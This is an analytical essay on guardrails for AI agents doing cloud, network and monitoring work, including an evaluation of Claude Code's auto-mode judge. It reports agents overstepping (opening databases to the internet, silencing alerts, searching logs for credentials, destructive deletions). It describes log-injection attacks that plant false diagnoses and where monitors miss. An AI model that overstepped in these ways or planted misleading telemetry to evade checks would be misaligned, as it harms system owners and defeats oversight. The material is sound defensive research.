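For uploads, the condition on resources matters most. AWS gives the example of a developer who has both a personal AWS account and a work login. The developer can create a bucket in the personal account that accepts uploads from the work login, and company data can then leave under valid credentials, intentionally or not. An agent running with the work login could also upload data to that bucket.

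AWS's remedy is a policy that covers every identity in the organisation. In simplified form:

```
deny   every action on every resource
if     the resource's organisation is not ours
```

This is a contextual rule, and AWS does the lookup itself through the `aws:ResourceOrgID` condition. Nobody has to maintain a list of approved buckets, because the rule allows any bucket the company owns, including new ones, and blocks buckets owned by anyone else, regardless of their names.

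Most companies need exceptions. AWS's machine-learning service, SageMaker AI, keeps ready-made models in buckets that AWS owns, and a business partner may need to exchange files through its own bucket. For a partner's bucket, AWS recommends checking both the name and the account that owns it. If the partner deletes the bucket, somebody else can create one with the same name, and an exception based on the name alone would then allow the company's files to be sent to the new owner.

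A company can put the same check on its private network's connection to AWS, known as a VPC endpoint, where it also covers people using credentials from outside the organisation, to whom the organisation's policy does not apply. AWS warns against requiring only that the resource and the requester belong to the same organisation, because an outsider who uses their own login to reach their own bucket meets that requirement. The endpoint's policy has to name the company's organisation explicitly to block such requests.

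### What a data perimeter leaves undecided

A data perimeter would probably not have stopped Anthropic's report from reaching the public site. AWS applies these policies to requests for AWS services, and an agent can publish a file on an independent website without making such a request. A company needs another control for that traffic, such as a web proxy or a guardrail on the agent itself.

The ownership check also does not distinguish between the company's own buckets. If an agent copies a customer list into a bucket that every employee can read, the data moves from one trusted resource to another, so the check does not stop it. AWS describes perimeters as coarse-grained and tells customers they still have to make finer decisions about access.

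AWS's *Perimeter implementation* describes another gap that affects agents administering infrastructure. Some requests change a resource the company owns so that it shares data with somebody outside. For example, an agent might share a database snapshot with an outside account. The request passes the ownership check because the company owns the snapshot and the outside account appears only as a setting.

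AWS suggests allowing only privileged roles to make such changes. Where that isn't practical, a company can run a program that reacts to each change, checks by account number whether the target belongs to the organisation, and undoes the change if it doesn't. Some data may have left before the change is undone. A guardrail that reads the agent's action before it runs could make the same check and stop the change.

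Some traffic also bypasses the checks on the network. A VPC endpoint handles requests only to its own region, so it misses uploads to a bucket in another region. Laptops are harder to deal with because they can leave the network. In AWS's example, a laptop downloads data on the company's network, then joins public Wi-Fi and uploads the data to a personal bucket. The organisation's policy still applies if the request uses a work login, but not if it uses a personal one. Developers often run coding agents on laptops, where both kinds of login may be available.

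### Checking who can read the destination

Checking only who owns the destination would not have been enough for the public download page in the table, because the company owns the page but anyone can read it. For code, Anthropic fills this gap by looking up a repository's visibility and classing the destination as public, private or trusted. The lookup also covers pull requests, which propose changes to a repository. The guardrail has one set of rules for where secrets can go and another for information that may be confidential.

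A guardrail needs to check who owns a repository as well as whether it is private. If an agent uploads code to a stranger's private repository, the stranger and anyone they have given access can read it, even though the public can't.

By default, according to Anthropic, Claude Code's guardrail trusts only the folder Claude is working in and the remote repositories already configured for that project. Anthropic says the guardrail treats any other destination as a potential target for exfiltration, so it blocks uploads to the company's other repositories and to team buckets until somebody adds them to the trusted list. A new user can therefore expect some false alarms about ordinary destinations, and the remedy is to add what the company owns to the list.

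The guardrail also treats a repository as private unless its host and name indicate otherwise, which Anthropic counts among its conservative assumptions. This is cautious for the source repository, since private code should stay where it is. For the destination, it would be more cautious to assume the repository is public, so checking its actual visibility is particularly useful there.

The published figures don't show how much the new check of repository visibility helps, because they don't separate its effect from that of two other changes. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, Anthropic gave the guardrail information about repository visibility and unsaved work, along with the new rules on sensitive data. The share of attacks that the guardrail missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the test attacks that Anthropic had never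 seen, it caught about half of the ones it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught.

Anthropic designed the guardrail never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so it doesn't have to judge whether the user authorised the transfer. A user who wants to send them has to run the command personally or switch to another mode. The guardrail still has to judge which destinations are outside, and if it mistakes an outside destination for an internal one, the strict rule won't block the transfer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the guardrail may allow a risky action if it doesn't have enough context about the user's environment.

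### Opening a database to cure a timeout

AWS's identity policies don't control connections to everything AWS hosts. AWS gives the example of a MySQL database on its RDS service, which has an ordinary network address inside the customer's private network. The customer has to use firewalls and the database's own logins to keep unauthorized users out. An agent that can edit the firewall can therefore remove one of the database's main protections.

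In He and Yu's invented case of a database connection that keeps timing out, the agent adds a firewall rule that lets in every kind of traffic, on every port, from the address range `0.0.0.0/0`. The number after the slash is how many of the 32 bits in an address are fixed. A range with *n* fixed bits contains 2^(32 − *n*) addresses, so `/32` is a single address, `/24` is 256 addresses, and `/0` is all 4.3 billion.

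He and Yu argue that a static policy engine can confirm that the agent is allowed to manage firewalls, but can't detect that public access is out of proportion to the problem, because it lacks the context of the incident.

That is true of a policy that checks only permissions. But a rule can forbid `0.0.0.0/0` without knowing anything about the timeout, because it is a fixed pattern and hardly any company has a good reason to open a database to the whole internet. He and Yu use static rules as a baseline, and those rules forbid public access to administrative ports. In discussing related work, they also describe such rules as effective at limiting public access.

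The rule has to handle two complications, neither of which needs a judge. The agent writes its change for Terraform, which expresses "all ports" by setting the first and last port to 0 and the protocol to "-1". A rule that only checked whether port 22, the usual port for remote logins, lies between 0 and 0 would miss this. The rule should also look up what the firewall protects, because a public website has to accept connections from every address.

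He and Yu's experiment doesn't show how static rules perform on firewall changes, because the reported results combine identity and network security scenarios with others on databases and Kubernetes. Identity and network security account for 160 of the 500 scenarios, and the dangerous templates include opening administrative ports to the public, which the baseline rules forbid. The experiment also tests reviewers of proposed changes, so it doesn't measure how often an agent that configures networks would propose a bad one.

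### A narrower range that nobody needs

Suppose the agent opens the database only to `10.0.0.0/16`, the company's internal network range. The range contains 65,536 addresses, none on the public internet. Internal ranges are common in firewall rules, so a guardrail that banned them would interrupt a lot of routine work. But if only one application needs the database, the change may let in every other machine in the company.

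A program can work out what such a change would do by using reachability analysis. It reads the network's configuration, including its routes, firewalls and addresses, and calculates which machines could connect to which others, without sending any traffic. A connection is possible only if there is a route from the source to the destination and every firewall along the way allows it. AWS's Reachability Analyzer is one such tool.

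Let *B* be the set of connections that are possible before the change, *A* the set possible after it, and *T* the set that the task needs. The program can then check three things:

- If *B* already contains all of *T*, the configuration wasn't blocking the connection, and the timeout has some other cause.
- If *A* does not contain all of *T*, the change won't fix the problem.
- Whatever is in *A* but in neither *B* nor *T* is access that the change adds and the task doesn't need.

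This resembles the comparison of access policies that AWS makes with Zelkova, applied to connections instead of permissions.

In an invented example, a network has 1,000 machines. The application that needs the database runs on one of 20 machines in the range `10.0.12.0/24`. The database's firewall already admits only those 20. But somebody has deleted the route from those machines to the database, so the application's requests never arrive, and the agent wrongly blames the firewall. (He and Yu also describe the underlying fault in their case as a routing issue.) The other 980 machines have a working route, but the firewall blocks them. The database has no public address.

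| Change | Addresses named in the new firewall rule | Application can connect | Other machines that gain access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the database to `0.0.0.0/0` | 4.3 billion | no | 980 |
| Open it to `10.0.0.0/16` | 65,536 | no | 980 |
| Admit only the application's address | 1 | no | 0 |
| Restore the deleted route | none | yes | 19 |

A surface rule for `0.0.0.0/0` catches the first change and misses the second, although both have the same effect on this network. Reachability analysis catches both. Each change lets in 980 machines that don't need the database, and the application still can't connect. A contextual rule can reject such a change without anyone having to judge the agent's intent.

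The analysis also covers only the network as it is today, when the database has no public address and the internet can't reach it whatever the firewall allows. If an engineer gives the database a public address next month, the `0.0.0.0/0` rule will expose it to everyone, and the engineer may never have looked at the firewall. The cruder rule avoids this problem by banning the pattern outright, so it makes sense to keep it even when the analysis finds no immediate danger.

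### What the configuration cannot settle

The example was easy because the agent had misdiagnosed the fault. Suppose instead that the route works and the firewall is blocking the application. The agent could fix the timeout by allowing only the application's address, which gives no other machine access. Allowing the group of 20 machines or the whole internal network would also fix it, but would give access to 19 or 999 other machines.

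The smallest change, a rule for one address, may not be the best. If the company replaces its servers automatically and each replacement gets a new address in the group's range, that rule will stop working at the next replacement, so admitting the group of 20 would be reasonable. Some firewalls avoid the problem by letting a rule name a set of machines, regardless of their addresses. Where that isn't possible, somebody who knows how the company runs its servers has to decide how much extra access is acceptable.

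The analysis also depends on *T*, the connections the task needs, and "fix the timeout" doesn't specify any. The agent shouldn't supply *T*, just as it shouldn't supply the expected number of rows in a deletion. If it believes every internal machine needs the database, it will include all those connections in *T*, and the check will pass.

Firewall logs can supply some of the missing evidence. A log of refused connections should show whether the firewall has been blocking the application's requests. If complete logs contain no refusals, the firewall probably isn't the cause and opening it further won't help. Checking them could have corrected the agent in the invented network before it changed anything. But an intruder's refused attempts look much the same as a misconfigured application's, so the log can't establish who should have access.

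Agents also close connections, for instance when asked to remove unused firewall rules. Reachability analysis can list every connection that would be lost, those in *B* but not in *A*, but it can't show whether anybody still needs them. A month of traffic records would show a nightly backup, but not a yearly job that closes the accounts.

A connection that everyone agrees on can still carry the wrong data. An application that needs to reach the database to look up a customer's booking could use the same connection to copy the whole customer table, so the analysis can understate the danger of an opening. It can also overstate the danger, because a machine that can reach the database may lack a password for it.

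A company can limit the harm from mistakes by making new firewall openings temporary, so that each one closes after an hour unless an engineer confirms it. This protects less than Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, because an opening takes effect at once and someone can copy data before it closes.

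## Observability: logs and alerts as target and as evidence

A firewall log of refused connections is one part of a company's observability data, also called telemetry. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, divides telemetry into three kinds. Logs are text records of single events, such as an error or a login. Metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use. Traces each follow one request through all the services that handle it and show where it slowed down or failed. An alert goes off when a measurement crosses a set limit or departs from its usual pattern.

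*A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia et al., 2025) covers AI for IT operations (AIOps), including detecting failures, finding their causes and helping with repairs. An agent for this work reads telemetry to find the cause of an alert. It may also edit the monitoring itself, for example to stop a false alert that goes off every night and wears out the people who answer it.

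An agent can leak or destroy the data in observability tools, as it can with a database. But agents, guardrails and people also use that data to decide what to do to other systems. In Microsoft's example, the Azure agent proposed restarting a service because of a memory reading of 94%. The restart command would have been the same if that reading had been wrong.

There is less published evidence on observability tools than on cloud identity, databases and networks. Companies have described real cases in which an agent chose the wrong role, deleted a live database or tried to publish an internal report, but there seem to be no comparable accounts of an agent silencing an alarm. The best research is on agents misled by manipulated telemetry, and it took place in test environments.

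| Threat | Dangerous version | Harmless twin | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry carries secrets or personal data | Log every field of requests that include passwords | Log every field of requests that include only product numbers | What the fields contain, and who can read the log |
| A log search collects credentials | Search for "token" to find one that works | Search for "token" to find out why logins fail | What the task needs from the results |
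| A change reduces visibility | Raise an alert's threshold during an outage | Raise it because a sensor is faulty | Whether the alert reflects a real fault |
| An agent acts on a false or outdated reading | Restart a server because of an hour-old memory figure | Restart it because of a current one | The reading's age and origin |

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the software around an agent label each piece of text the agent reads for confidentiality, meaning how sensitive the text is, and integrity, meaning how far to trust its source. Secrets in telemetry and searches for credentials are confidentiality problems, while false readings are an integrity problem. Neither label helps when a change reduces visibility, because the missing data never reaches anyone.

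### Secrets in the logs

Yang lists "a credential printed to a log" among single mistakes that can do irreversible damage, next to deleting a whole file system. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't undo anything somebody has already done with it. Log entries may also end up in a search index, a backup and an outside supplier's service, and many more people can usually read them than can read the password store.

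An agent can leak secrets into logs through a sensible debugging step. If logins are failing, it may switch on detailed logging, and the program then writes each request to the log in full, including passwords. The same command is harmless in a program that handles no secrets.

Surface rules catch the simplest case, a command that prints a key. AgentTrust has 37 rules that suggest safer alternatives to commands it has flagged. One of them suggests counting the settings that have the key's name instead of printing the key. The count shows whether the key is there, which is often all the agent needed to check.

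For secrets that programs write to the log themselves, the usual protection is redaction before export, which removes sensitive values before an entry leaves the machine that produced it. Suppose a failed login produces this entry:

```
time=03:47  page=/login  user=dana@example.com  password=hunter7  error=timeout
```

A redaction program can look for values that resemble passwords, or it can keep an approved list of fields (here `time`, `page` and `error`) and drop everything else. The approved list is safer because a new field stays out of the log until somebody adds it. Neither method needs a judge, but both have trouble with free text. For example, an error message might quote a customer's complaint that mentions an illness, which contains no pattern to match.

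If the user's address is dropped, an engineer may not be able to tell whether one customer or a thousand hit the error. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers in an agent's audit records, and the method would suit customer identifiers too. A keyed hash uses a secret key to turn an identifier into a code. The same identifier always produces the same code, so the engineer can count customers without learning who they are. An ordinary hash, which has no key, would not protect a ten-digit phone number, because a computer can hash all 10 billion possible numbers and look for a match.

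### Searching the logs for credentials

The agent that searched configuration files for other people's tokens could also have searched logs, and its query would have looked just like an engineer's.

Guardrails that mainly check changes do little to check searches. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and searching text run without a check by the judge because they can't modify anything, so the judge's rule against scanning credential stores doesn't apply to them. AgentTrust has a detector for a three-step sequence in which an agent searches for credentials, reads them and transmits them. An agent debugging a login may also take the first two steps, so only the third distinguishes an attack from debugging, and by then the agent already has the credential.

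If a company redacts tokens when it writes its logs, nobody has to judge why an agent is searching them. The agent can still find out that logins failed because a token had expired, but a thief would find no token to use. This is better than asking a judge to work out the agent's purpose, although it doesn't protect logs that were written without redaction.

### Turning the monitoring down

Some changes that reduce visibility are lexical threats, which a rule can catch from the text of a command. An audit log records who did what in a system, and an agent rarely has a good reason to switch it off. AgentTrust has a group of "anti-forensics" rules that cover clearing logs and wiping command history. Anthropic's default rules also block agents from disabling logging or taking other actions that make a system harder to monitor or defend.

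Engineers often have good reasons to make smaller changes. They routinely mute monitors during planned maintenance, and a guardrail can decide whether to allow this by checking that the maintenance calendar lists those machines at that time. Shortening retention, the length of time a company keeps its logs, saves money. But if an intruder got in a month ago, cutting retention from 90 days to 7 deletes the evidence, and changing the setting back does not restore it. A guardrail would have to check whether an investigation or a legal duty requires the older records.

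Sampling is harder to judge because the loss depends on chance. Many companies store only a fraction of their traces. Suppose a rare fault affects 100 of the million requests a service handles each day. If the company keeps a random 10% of its traces, it will capture about 10 examples a day. If an agent cuts the share to 1%, the company will capture an average of one a day, and the chance of capturing none on a given day is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The cut is harmless for a team that only studies average speeds, but it could delay a team hunting the rare fault by several days.

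Reducing visibility may matter mainly because of what the agent does next. In another of AgentTrust's sequences, an agent lists what exists, disables a safety mechanism and then deletes in bulk. Disabling the mechanism destroys nothing, but it makes the deletion harder to stop or notice.

In the AgentTrust experiment, 27 of the new test actions concern observability. Yang gives no example of these and doesn't report how many are harmless and how many are dangerous, so the paper doesn't show how well rules and judges handle such cases.

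The published results show that the category includes actions that deserved a warning or something stronger. The Opus 4.8 judge got 6 of the category's 27 actions wrong but raised only one false alarm in the whole set of 189, so at least 5 of those 6 errors must have been on such actions. The results don't settle whether the category is mainly a test of over-blocking, as its name suggests.

### A threshold raised from 2% to 10%

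An invented example shows what a guardrail would need to know about a change to an alert. An online shop has an alert that goes off when more than 2% of requests to its checkout fail. The checkout receives 10,000 requests a minute, 9,500 from customers and 500 from a sensor, a program that places test orders to make sure the checkout works.

An agent handles the same alert on two different nights, once when the sensor is faulty and once when the checkout is. Both times, 600 requests a minute fail, the alert shows an error rate of 6%, and the agent stops the alert by raising the threshold to 10% with the same command.

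| Record | Faulty sensor | Real outage |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 6% | 6% |
| Sensor's requests that fail | 500 of 500 | 30 of 500 |
| Customers' requests that fail | 100 of 9,500 (1.1%) | 570 of 9,500 (6.0%) |
| Completed orders | as usual | fewer than usual |
| Engineers' tickets | a report from two days ago that the sensor's password had expired | none |
| Recent changes to the checkout | none | a new version ten minutes before the alert |

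A contextual rule can distinguish the two nights by ignoring the sensor and comparing the customers' error rate with the old 2% threshold. On the first night, the error rate is 1.1%, so the alert is false and silencing it is reasonable. On the second night, the error rate is 6.0%, so the rule stops the change.

This case depends on which source is faulty, and the agent must not supply that fact, just as it must not supply the expected number of rows in a deletion. The ticket is better evidence because an engineer wrote it, and did so before the alert. Without the ticket, the sensor's failures might deserve more attention, since a test order can reveal a broken payment method before any customer tries to use it.

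This check depends on approvals and the order of events, which agents' own records often leave out. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing records of agents' work through a monitoring program. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so rules that depended on earlier events could only flag risky types of action. Here, such rules would flag every threshold change on both nights.

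Raising the threshold is a poor remedy even on the first night. The alert now needs more than 1,000 failures a minute to go off. The broken sensor contributes 500 of them, so the alert will go off only if more than about 5% of customers' requests fail. Once somebody repairs the sensor, that figure rises to 10%, five times the limit the shop originally chose. If the agent had excluded the sensor and left the threshold at 2%, it would also have stopped the false alarm, and the alert would still go off at 190 failed customer requests a minute.

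An expiry date would limit the damage from the cruder change. A guardrail can require one on every muted alert and raised threshold, whatever the agent's reason for the change. The old setting then returns the next morning unless somebody renews the new one. The agent should not be allowed to do this, because it could keep renewing the change indefinitely. An expiry date would help little on the second night, because by morning the shop has already lost a night's orders. It works best for changes that were reasonable at first and that everyone then forgot.

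### Readings that are out of date or planted

An agent can also do damage when the monitoring settings are right but the data is wrong. If a program that measures memory crashes, a dashboard may keep showing its last reading. A log may contain no errors because nothing failed or because the logging itself failed. A contextual rule can handle some of these cases by, for example, requiring a reading less than five minutes old before a restart and treating missing data as unknown instead of zero. Claude Code's judge could not make such a check itself because it does not see what the agent's tools return.

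A recent reading can still be false, sometimes because an outsider has tampered with it. Many log entries quote something a visitor sent, such as a username or a page address, so anyone who can use a public website can get some text into its logs. In a paper first released in August 2025, Pasquini and colleagues used this to plant a false explanation of a fault and a harmful remedy, such as going back to an old version of a program with known security holes.

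They tested three sample applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service) with two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful remedies, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. An attack counted as successful if the agent's final answer contained the harmful remedy, whether or not anyone carried it out. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1, so current models may well resist better. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the harmful remedy, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 cases they checked by hand.

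Cruder prompt injections, such as telling the agent to ignore its instructions, never worked when the researchers tried them on one of the easiest combinations, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in more than half of those runs. The planted explanations succeeded because they resembled evidence, which an agent investigating incidents is supposed to act on. *AIRGuard*'s principle that data can inform but only authority can authorise does not help much here, because the agent already had the authority to repair the fault and the planted text misled it about how to do so.

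Programs that detect prompt injection did badly for a similar reason. Two of the three that Pasquini and colleagues tested flagged none of the planted explanations, and the third flagged 15%. The agents often added true details they had looked up, such as the exact version of the server software, which made the false diagnosis more convincing. The researchers expect this to mislead human reviewers too, but they did not test any.

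### Removing what outsiders wrote

AIOpsShield, the defence in the same paper, removes the parts of a log entry that an outsider could have written, without checking whether the entry is true.

Before the agent is deployed, AIOpsShield sends requests containing a unique marker to the application's public pages and then searches all the telemetry for it. An outsider can write to any field where the marker appears. For each type of loosely structured entry, a language model drafts a pattern that separates the outsider's text from the rest, and the researchers suggest that a person check the result. After deployment, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a placeholder such as `User#12` before the agent reads the entry. The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell when a single user is causing all the errors. Engineers can read the original text.

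None of the attacks succeeded against agents protected by AIOpsShield. However, AIOpsShield finds the fields to protect with the same program that delivered the attacks, so the test shows that the placeholders work in the fields it finds, but not how many it misses. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only as complete as this search, and that entries without a regular structure may go unprotected. They argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read their own source code and an attacker usually can't. A company would presumably have to repeat the search whenever a new version of its software writes new kinds of entry.

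The placeholders seem to do little harm to ordinary work. On 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, each run three times without an attack, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and in 17 with it. But the agent failed every run of five tasks either way, so only 21 of the 36 runs could have revealed a loss. The tasks also covered only two faults, a missing database user and a wrongly configured port, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. If a service crashed whenever a customer's name contained an unusual character, an agent that saw only `User#12` would struggle to find the cause.

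Removing the text avoids a problem with labelling it as untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if a summary takes the lowest trust label of anything in it, one untrusted line makes the whole summary untrusted. An agent that reads a web server's logs would encounter such a line almost at once, and a rule against acting on untrusted data would then stop it from repairing anything.

A guardrail can also check the remedy instead of the evidence. Two of the three harmful remedies in the experiment were installing software from an unapproved source and reverting to a version with known security holes. A contextual rule can look up the source in the company's approved list and the version in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It would stop both actions even if the agent, its judge and the engineer on duty all accepted the false diagnosis. The third, a change of settings that weakens security,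 can take too many forms for a single lookup to catch.

### Records the agent cannot change

After an incident, investigators need at least one record that the agent could not have altered. Shah and Kathrotia have the software around the model keep the records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The software writes them to a store the agent can't modify.

It also links the records in a hash chain. Each record *r*ᵢ gets a hash, a short code that a function H calculates from the record and the previous hash:

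*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

If somebody alters record 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who kept a copy of hash 100 elsewhere will find that it no longer matches. The chain reveals the change but can't prevent it or recover the original record. Somebody who controls the whole store could recalculate every hash, a case Shah and Kathrotia exclude from their threat model.

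A company can make that case less likely by keeping the audit log in a separate cloud account, run by different people. The agent's role can add records there but not change or delete them, so even an agent that gained full control of its own account could not erase the record of what it had already done. PocketOS lost access to its backups along with its data because one request affected both, and a log kept in the same account as the systems it describes is at similar risk.

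The agent could still stop new records from being sent, because the setting that sends them is in the account it controls, so the rule against switching off audit logs is still useful. The second account also needs an alert that fires when records stop arriving, and the agent should not have permission to mute it.

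## Claude Code's auto mode: a judge of authorisation in daily use

Auto mode, the guardrail in Anthropic's Claude Code, has a language model read part of the conversation between the user and the agent and decide whether the user authorised a risky action. An audit log can show that an agent deleted a branch, but often only the conversation shows whether anybody wanted it deleted. Anthropic published the design in March 2026 and made auto mode the default for many users in August.

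Published miss rates for auto mode range from under 6% to 81%. The low figures come mainly from invented attempts to leak data, which look wrong whatever the user asked for. The highest comes from an independent test in which the agent had to choose among several similar targets, only some of which belonged to the user.

### Which actions reach the judge

Most actions never reach the judge. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check, and it follows the user's allow rules unless they are so broad that the agent could run any program. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check. Anthropic reasons that developers can review these edits because version control records them.

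Everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In the March version the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in two stages. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it passes the action, the action runs. Otherwise it gets the same prompt again with a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. This slower stage therefore runs only on the few actions that look suspicious.

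The prompt tells the judge to check an action against the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user asked for. The judge has to consider what the action would really do. For instance, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge assesses the script's contents.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task. If the agent is blocked three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code brings in the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

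### What the judge does not read

The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results its tools return.

Because the judge doesn't see the agent's explanations, the agent can't use them to talk it into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved something similar earlier. The check also works on a model that hides its real reasons, as long as the action itself breaks a rule. But the judge also misses true explanations, such as an agent's good reason to believe that it created the branch it is about to delete.

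Leaving tool results out of the judge's input protects it from prompt injection. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's keys to an outside address "for validation". The judge doesn't receive the file, but its input shows that the user didn't ask to send keys anywhere. A separate program scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text. The drawback is that the judge can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the judge can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

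Anthropic also tested the judge with other inputs. When the agent's explanations and tool results were included, the judge did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. With only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. This follows from the twin-pair argument, since a deletion the user asked for and one the agent thought of can be the same command.

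An accidental finding in another experiment suggests that the user's words carry a lot of weight in auto mode's decisions. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, wanted auto mode's verdict on particular actions, so they had to instruct the agent to propose those actions. When they put that instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action they tried. To get verdicts on the actions themselves, they had to move the instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts.

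Relying on the user's messages causes a problem when one agent hands work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so anything the first agent tells it to do looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions at the handover, while the user's own request is still available for comparison. When the results come back, it also reviews what the second agent did.

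### The March results

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. A false positive is a harmless action auto mode blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous one it allows.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | false positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | false negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
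| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | false negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The miss rate on overeager actions more than doubles.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of the three for an ordinary user whose agent goes too far. It is also the least certain, since 9 misses in 52 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

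The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions may also make the rate too low. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a judge would probably find those harder to catch too. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to choose among designs, so the chosen design may do a little better on these 52 actions than on new ones.

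### A vague request taken as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Force-pushing overwrites the shared history of a code repository. In one example the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), which doesn't mention force-pushing. In others the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the judge treated that approval as covering the next one.

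Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The prompt already told the judge to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user said otherwise. Applied literally, this would forbid a lot of what users want. Somebody who says "clean up my branches" usually wants some branches deleted but leaves the agent to work out which, and rewording the judge's prompt can't supply that missing detail. A judge that requires explicit instructions will block much of this work, while one that infers what the user meant will sometimes be wrong.

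Judges can do much better when somebody has written the permission down. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, took 50 operations, such as issuing a refund, and placed each in four situations that differed only in the evidence of permission. Two situations allowed the operation, for example because a manager's delegation was still active, and two forbade it, for example because the manager had withdrawn the delegation. Two of the eight guardrails tested made no mistakes on the 160 test cases. Another, which looks for harmful content rather than missing permission, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

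Jing and colleagues did not test auto mode, but their result suggests that capable models can apply a clear permission. The instruction "Clean up the PR" does not give them one. A guardrail could ask the user for clear permission each time, but that would bring back the interruptions that auto mode exists to remove.

### Eight correct blocks and forty wrong ones

When dangerous actions are rare, wrong blocks can outnumber correct ones even at a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Nobody has published the true share of dangerous actions, but if 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would block about 8 of them, given its miss rate of 17%. It would also block 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which is about 40, so only about one block in six would be correct.

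In general, if *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

*d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*]

The answer depends heavily on *d*:

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Blocks that are correct | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% | 0.2 |
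| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% | 2 |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% | 17 |

The example also shows why Anthropic accepts the extra misses from the second stage. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the first stage alone would catch 9 of them instead of 8, but it would also block about 850 harmless ones.

Forty wrong blocks are tolerable if each causes little disruption. According to Anthropic, the agent usually finds another way after one retry. A single correct block can prevent far more disruption than those forty cause. In one session at Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude when it tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

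But the number of blocks doesn't measure how much harm a guardrail prevents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, reports that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a payroll and software company, included a block. Both of Anthropic's August posts treat this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". If dangerous actions are as rare as in the example, most of those blocks were mistakes. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the blocks he met made sense, but somebody would have to check a sample to estimate how many were correct.

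### People who approve almost everything

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve each command. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's March post, and 97% according to its August one. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see the same kind of request dozens of times stop reading it.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because a careful user would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all of them were harmless. The steps people take to avoid the requests are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written rules that let shell commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules are broad enough to allow practically any program.

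Anthropic then directly tested how much attention people pay to approval requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

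Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

If the testers had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the number caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. They refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past auto mode were apparently harder for people to catch as well.

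The testers and auto mode judged the same commands, so the comparison is fair in that respect, and the gap is far too large to be chance. Fatigue probably plays a part, since testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. But they missed most of them even at the start, so fatigue can't be the main reason. The testers were working in an artificial project with nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully.

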